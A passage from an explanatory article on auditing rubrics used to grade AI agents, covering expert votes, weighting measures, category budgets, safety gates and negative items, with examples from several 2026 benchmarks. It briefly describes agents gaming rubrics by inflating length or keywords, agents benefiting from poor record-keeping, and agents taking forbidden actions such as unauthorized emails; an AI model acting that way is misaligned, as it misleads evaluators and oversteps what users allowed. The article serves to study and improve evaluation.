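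Kappa can also be low just because one label is rare, so the auditor should report how the disagreement changes the result. If one labeler classed the ablation item as interpretive and the other chose a Methods item instead, interpretive items hold 12.5% or 5% of the weight, depending on whose labels the auditor uses.

### What the rubric leaves out

The main risk here is what Samuel Messick, a theorist of test validity, called construct underrepresentation, where a test covers too little of the quality it should measure. A driving test with only written questions has this fault. The opposite fault, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when a score depends on something outside that quality, such as neat handwriting.

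*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to the rubrics that language models use for grading. A research rubric underrepresents its construct if soundness is central to good research but carries little weight in the rubric. The rubrics in Scale AI's experiment may well have this problem, since 90.2% of their weight is on presence-based items.

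Experts should write down what good work requires before they see the rubric. If they only rate the existing items, they may miss a requirement the rubric omits. The twenty-item tree, for instance, has no item on whether the comparison with the older method is fair. When Aich and colleagues deleted half the items from 60 rubrics, the remaining items looked as essential as before.

Their method therefore starts from the task instructions. Five simulated experts propose objectives, which receive weights $W_j$, and then rate how well each rubric item serves each objective. From the ratings and the item weights comes $A_j$, the share of the rubric's weight that goes to objective *j*. The measure of representativeness is

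$$1 - \mathrm{JSD}(W \,\|\, A),$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Suppose experts would give 30% of the weight to methods, 20% to experiments, 20% to matching numbers and 30% to soundness. The twenty-item tree gives them 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. If each item serves only one objective, representativeness is a high 0.95, even though soundness gets less than half of its intended weight. Reporting that soundness gets 12.5% instead of 30% is clearer.

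### Votes on what is essential

For the items that do exist, experts can vote on which ones the work must meet. In 1975, C. H. Lawshe proposed the content validity ratio (CVR) to summarize such votes. If $n_i$ of *N* experts call item *i* essential, then

$$\mathrm{CVR}_i = \frac{n_i - N/2}{N/2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. Aich and colleagues use five voters and treat an item as core when its ratio is above zero, so three votes are enough. This rule is lenient, since half of all items would become core if the five voters tossed coins.

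They then compare the votes with the weights in three ways. Rank agreement is the Spearman correlation between the items' weights and their CVRs. It is 1 when the two orders match and negative when the more essential items tend to have lower weights. Core weight share is the part of the total weight that the core items hold. Failure score retention (FSR) is the highest score that work can keep after failing one core item and meeting everything else. When all weights are positive, with $e_i$ for the effective weight of item *i* and *C* for the set of core items, the last two are

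$$\text{core weight share} = \sum_{i \in C} e_i, \qquad \mathrm{FSR} = 1 - \min_{i \in C} e_i .$$

Suppose all five experts mark the same six items in the twenty-item tree as essential, both Findings items and four of the Methods items, and nobody votes for the rest. The core weight share is 2 × 0.125 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.45. Failure score retention is 0.95, because work can fail one core Methods item and lose only 5% of the score. Rank agreement is 0.63.

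Failure score retention depends on the core item with the lowest weight, here one of the Methods items, so it doesn't reflect the ablation item, whose failure leaves a score of 87.5%. It also rises with the length of the rubric, and is 0.99 for any rubric of 100 equally weighted items. Listing the score left after failing each core item is more informative than reporting only the worst case.

A rubric can also have a high core weight share without measuring soundness, because many essential items are checkable. In the example, the ablation item supplies only 12.5 of the 45 percentage points. The share depends on how many expert votes the auditor requires to count an item as core. If only three of the five experts had voted for the Methods items and the auditor required a unanimous vote, the core weight share would fall to 0.25 and failure score retention to 0.875.

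### Ten rubrics with backward weights

Aich and colleagues calculated these measures for 60 rubrics written by human experts, none of which were for replicating research. Half came from GDPval, a test of professional tasks, and half from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

The core weight share averaged 0.835, and failure score retention averaged 0.950. The twenty-item tree has the same retention but puts far less weight on core items. Rank agreement could be calculated for only 48 rubrics, because every item in the other 12 received the same votes. It averaged 0.195, so the weights followed the votes only loosely. It was negative in 10 of the 48, where the less essential items tended to carry more weight.

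The experts who voted were simulated. For each task, GPT-5.5 read the instructions, wrote five one-line profiles, such as a cardiologist and a documentation auditor for a review of emergency heart care, and voted in each role. All five votes therefore reflect the same model's blind spots and are less independent than votes from five people. When a human author's weights conflict with these votes, the author may be right.

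Chance could also produce some of the negative results. The published average and test statistic imply that rank agreement had a standard deviation of about 0.30 across the 48 rubrics. The rubrics averaged about 15 items, and correlations between unrelated rankings of 15 items have a standard deviation of about 0.27. The evidence that weights and votes agree only weakly overall is therefore stronger than the evidence against any one of the ten rubrics.

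In a controlled test of how the measures respond to bad weights, the researchers moved weight from core items to other items in 35 of the rubrics and left the wording unchanged. The table's figures for the amount of weight moved are derived from the drop in core weight share.

| Share of total weight moved off core items | Core weight share | Failure score retention | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
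| None | 0.717 | 0.956 | 0.189 |
| About 25% | 0.471 | 0.974 | −0.522 |
| About 47% | 0.246 | 0.988 | −0.562 |
| About 63% | 0.083 | 0.996 | −0.562 |

Core weight share most clearly shows how much weight core items have lost. Rank agreement drops immediately and then stays almost level, because it uses only the order of the weights. Failure score retention rises by only 0.04, even when core items have lost nearly all their weight.

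Aich and colleagues also used 17 other measures, most of which concern the text or number of items. Only representativeness, the one measure whose formula includes the weights, changed when the weights did. Reviewing a rubric's wording is therefore no substitute for checking its weights.

### Diagnosing what is wrong with a rubric

The same study sorts rubric faults into nine types. Besides miscalibrated weights, they are subjective language, ungrounded verification, bundled requirements, missing criteria, excessive rigidity, redundancy, misalignment with the task, and hackability. A rubric is hackable if an answer can easily get a top score by inflating something superficial, such as its length or number of citations.

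To test whether the 17 measures can be used to identify a fault, Aich and colleagues made 720 corrupted rubrics by adding one fault at a time to the 60 originals. They used all eight faults other than bad weights. In 480 of the corrupted rubrics, the fault affected half of the items. A simple statistical classifier trained on how the measures changed identified the right fault in 75.0% of these 480. Claude Opus 4.8, given a rubric and its task, identified the right fault 56.7% of the time.

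The comparison favors the classifier, because it used the differences between each corrupted rubric and its original, while Claude was given only one version. Claude also had to recognize the 60 undamaged rubrics, and did so only 18% of the time. On the corrupted rubrics alone, its accuracy works out to about 61%. An auditor rarely has a clean original to compare with, so the 75.0% doesn't show how well the measures would work on an ordinary rubric. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosing one would require norms from a large collection of rubrics.

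Checking for two of the nine faults could push interpretive items out of a rubric. Subjective language covers terms such as "clear" or "appropriate" when the rubric doesn't tie them to objective expectations. Ungrounded verification covers items that require the grader to check a fact without supplying an answer, a source or a procedure. "The ablation supports the explanation given" could be marked as either fault. A rubric author who wanted the audit to find no faults could replace it with "the table includes an ablation", which is easier to mark but no longer tests the explanation.

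Under the definitions, an item with subjective wording is also acceptable if the rubric gives examples or decision rules. The author could keep the ablation item and add that it fails if only one version was tuned, or if the smaller model's size could explain the drop in accuracy. The grader still has to judge whether the explanation holds, but with more guidance.

The hackability category also helps identify shallow items. When the researchers rewrote half of a rubric's items to reward keywords, headings or length, the average CVR fell more than it did for any other fault. Subjective wording only slightly affected the measures. An auditor can therefore use the votes to find shallow items without treating every item that requires judgment as defective.

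### Testing the score against the final conclusion

Votes and weights reflect what people or models think matters. A stronger test compares rubric scores with an outcome that doesn't depend on those opinions. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test. Its 24 tasks give an agent raw data on where genes are active in a tissue and ask for a scientific conclusion. In one task, the agent has to identify which patterns of gene activity distinguish the parts of a lung tumor most closely related to its distant metastases.

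The agent chooses its answer from a fixed vocabulary, so a program can grade it as right or wrong. Four language models separately score the agent's analysis with a rubric covering decisions that should matter on any reasonable path to the answer, such as choosing the right comparison and avoiding known traps. Many of these items require more than the presence of a file or a number.

Of the 770 runs with valid scores from all four judges, 725 (94.2%) scored above zero on the rubric. Of all 792 runs, only 47 (5.9%) reached the right conclusion. Rubric scores averaged 72.2% for runs that passed and 45.8% for those that failed.

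The rubric score did help predict whether a run passed. A randomly chosen passing run had a higher score than a randomly chosen failing run 79% of the time. The correlation between score and outcome was only 0.24, but with so few passes it could hardly have exceeded 0.5, even if every passing run had outscored every failing one. Among the tenth of runs with the highest scores, 34.2% passed, about six times the overall rate, but the rest got the conclusion wrong. In the middle of the range, a higher score did not reliably mean a higher pass rate.

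The four judges' scores were closely correlated (0.93 on average), so adding more judges of the same kind would do little to close the gap between the score and the outcome.

Rubric scores also favored some models over others. With the same agent program, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 8 of 72 attempts and averaged 46.5% on the rubric, while GPT-5.4 passed 4 of 72 and averaged about 63%. The difference in passes could be chance, but GPT-5.4 clearly scored higher on the rubric. Diks and colleagues read 75 of the runs and found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models most often failed at the final decision, after doing much of the analysis well.

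An outside outcome can be wrong too. The program rejects any conclusion that isn't on the list of accepted answers, including a valid one that the benchmark's designers hadn't foreseen. An auditor should read some of the work that scored high on the rubric but failed the outcome check, to see which result is wrong. The auditor should also compare runs on the same task, because easy tasks could raise both rubric scores and pass rates. In this study, the link between rubric scores and how often repeated attempts passed was about as strong within tasks as across them.

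### Building unsound work on purpose

When no outside outcome exists, the auditor can create a submission with a known fault and have it graded. The forecasting replication that tuned only the full method is an example. It includes all the required code, logs and tables, and its numbers match the paper's. In the twenty-item tree, it scores 87.5% if the judge catches the fault, because it fails only the ablation item, and 100% if the judge misses it.

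A single score like this doesn't show whether the weights are reasonable, so the auditor needs another score to compare it with. Suppose a second replication tunes both versions fairly but skips some experiments and fails six of the eight Experiments items. It scores 81.25%, less than the unsound replication. If experts would trust the incomplete replication more, the weights rank the two in the wrong order.

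Poeltl and colleagues used planted faults to test their language-model judge. For each of the 109 criteria it marks, they made one spreadsheet that met the criterion and one that deliberately violated it. The judge graded each spreadsheet three times and missed 3.4% of the violations. On 12 spreadsheets made by agents, it missed 11.1% of the violations that experts found. Planted faults can therefore be easier to spot than real ones, even when the people planting them try not to make them obvious. Although failing this test reveals a clear problem with a rubric, a rubric that passes may still reward unsound work with faults that nobody thought to plant.

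### Fixed budgets for each category

The simplest remedy for bad weights is to decide how much each category is worth before writing its items. Poeltl and colleagues do this in MBABench-2.0. Each criterion has a base weight $b_i$ of 12, 5, 2 or 1, depending on its importance, and a factor $d_i$ that is normally 1. If category *c* has a budget of $W_c$, criterion *i* in that category receives

$$w_i = W_c \, \frac{b_i d_i}{\sum_{j \in c} b_j d_j}.$$

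Formatting has 36 of the 129 criteria (28%) but only 9.5% of the weight. Accuracy has three criteria (2%) and 19%.

$d_i$ is 0.35 for nine criteria that the input file already largely satisfies. This moves weight toward criteria that require new work, but only within a category. An unchanged file still scores at least about 50%.

In the twenty-item tree, budgets could follow the experts' weights of 30% for Methods, 20% for Experiments, 20% for matching numbers and 30% for soundness. The table compares the results with those from the original tree and a flat list, using the same six core items.

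| Measure | Flat list | Original tree | Fixed budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after failing only the ablation item | 95% | 87.5% | 70% |
| Core weight share | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Failure score retention | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Rank agreement | Undefined | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The unsound replication now scores 70% and the incomplete one 85%, so their order is reversed. Core weight share reflects the improvement, but rank agreement does not, because the weights keep essentially the same order. Failure score retention gets slightly worse because each Methods item is now worth only 3%, so an author who relied on that measure alone would reject the better weights.

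Budgets also let the author divide soundness into several items without changing its total weight. With a single item, 30% of the score depends on one verdict, which judges often get wrong. If the judge is right 77% of the time, splitting the budget equally among three items reduces the noise from 12.6 to 7.3 percentage points, or by less if the judge's errors overlap. The drawback is that work that fails only the ablation item would then lose 10% of the score instead of 30%.

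The budgets are still a matter of opinion. Poeltl and colleagues say that finance experts set the budgets in their paper by judgment. Benchmark designers can choose poor budgets as easily as poor weights, but readers can see and dispute 12 numbers more easily than 129.

### Gates and false alarms

A budget still lets other work make up for a failed conclusion, which a gate prevents. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, use one in a benchmark of agents that handle email, calendars, customer records and similar services. The score is

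$$S = s_{\text{safety}} \times (0.8\, s_{\text{completion}} + 0.2\, s_{\text{robustness}}),$$

where robustness measures how well the agent recovers from technical errors. The safety term is normally 1 and becomes 0 if the agent takes a forbidden action, such as emailing someone the task never authorized. There are 125 such rules across 86 of the 300 tasks.

A program enforces these rules by matching them against the agent's recorded actions. In a separate test, a language model read the full conversations and the grading program's code, but missed 12 of the 27 violations the program had found. When it also had the service logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. Gates therefore work best on conditions a program can check. For example, a research benchmark could have a gate against training on test data or reporting results that no recorded run produced.

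A gate on soundness would depend on a much less reliable verdict than a gate on something a program can check. If the judge is right 77% of the time, a gate that cancels the whole score gives zero to 23% of sound work. But if designers gate only what a program can check, they make the original imbalance worse. A missing log could then cancel the whole score, while an unsupported conclusion would lose only the weight of its item. Capping the score at, say, 60% when a gate fails is a compromise that limits the damage from a wrong verdict.

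False alarms also add up when a spreadsheet must meet many criteria. The judge in MBABench-2.0 wrongly reports a violation 1.82% of the time. If a spreadsheet had to meet all 109 criteria this judge marks, and the judge's errors were independent, a perfect spreadsheet would pass only 13.5% of the time ($0.9818^{109}$). Poeltl and colleagues instead require correct final calculations, which a program checks, and allow one to three other violations at each of four levels of importance. They estimate that a perfect spreadsheet then passes 94.6% of the time.

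Agents do much worse under this rule than under the weighted score. Claude Code with Fable 5.1 had an average weighted score between 86.9% and 90.1%, depending on its reasoning effort, yet no agent in the benchmark passed more than 16% of the tasks. The rule can also seem harsh. On one difficult task, the only agent that answered all 130 questions correctly still failed, because its dates were hard to change and the model it built broke when key inputs changed substantially. Because a gate applies to the whole result, its designers should also report the ungated score so that readers can see partial progress.

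Ye and colleagues treat minor and severe violations alike because they argue that even one irreversible forbidden action makes an agent unfit for use. They record the type of each violation, so other researchers can apply milder penalties without rerunning the agents.

### Negative items

A negative item subtracts points for a particular fault and leaves the positive weights unchanged. For example, the twenty-item tree could include the negative item "the agent tuned only one of the two versions", with a penalty of 30% of the positive total. If the judge marks this fault but passes all the other items, the score is 70%. The penalty equals the soundness budget, but adding it doesn't require taking weight from Methods or Experiments.

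Negative items only catch faults that the rubric's author has thought of, and the agent benefits when the judge misses one. A positive item gives credit only if the agent shows that both versions received equal tuning, while the agent keeps full marks on a negative item unless the judge finds that they did not. An agent could therefore gain by keeping poor records, so negative items work better when the rubric also requires a record of every run.

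Penalties also complicate the audit, because scoring programs handle them differently. Aich and colleagues add the size of the penalties to the denominator when they calculate failure score retention. If the rubric includes a penalty of 30%, failing only the ablation item leaves a score of 90.4% under their formula. Rao and Callison-Burch include only positive weights in the denominator of their scoring formula, so the same failure still leaves 87.5%. An auditor has to use the formula that the benchmark applies.

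Large penalties can also erase partial credit. Scores in Rao and Callison-Burch's formula can't fall below zero, so work that earns 25% and then loses 30% gets the same score as work that earns nothing. This matters most in training, which depends on differences between scores.
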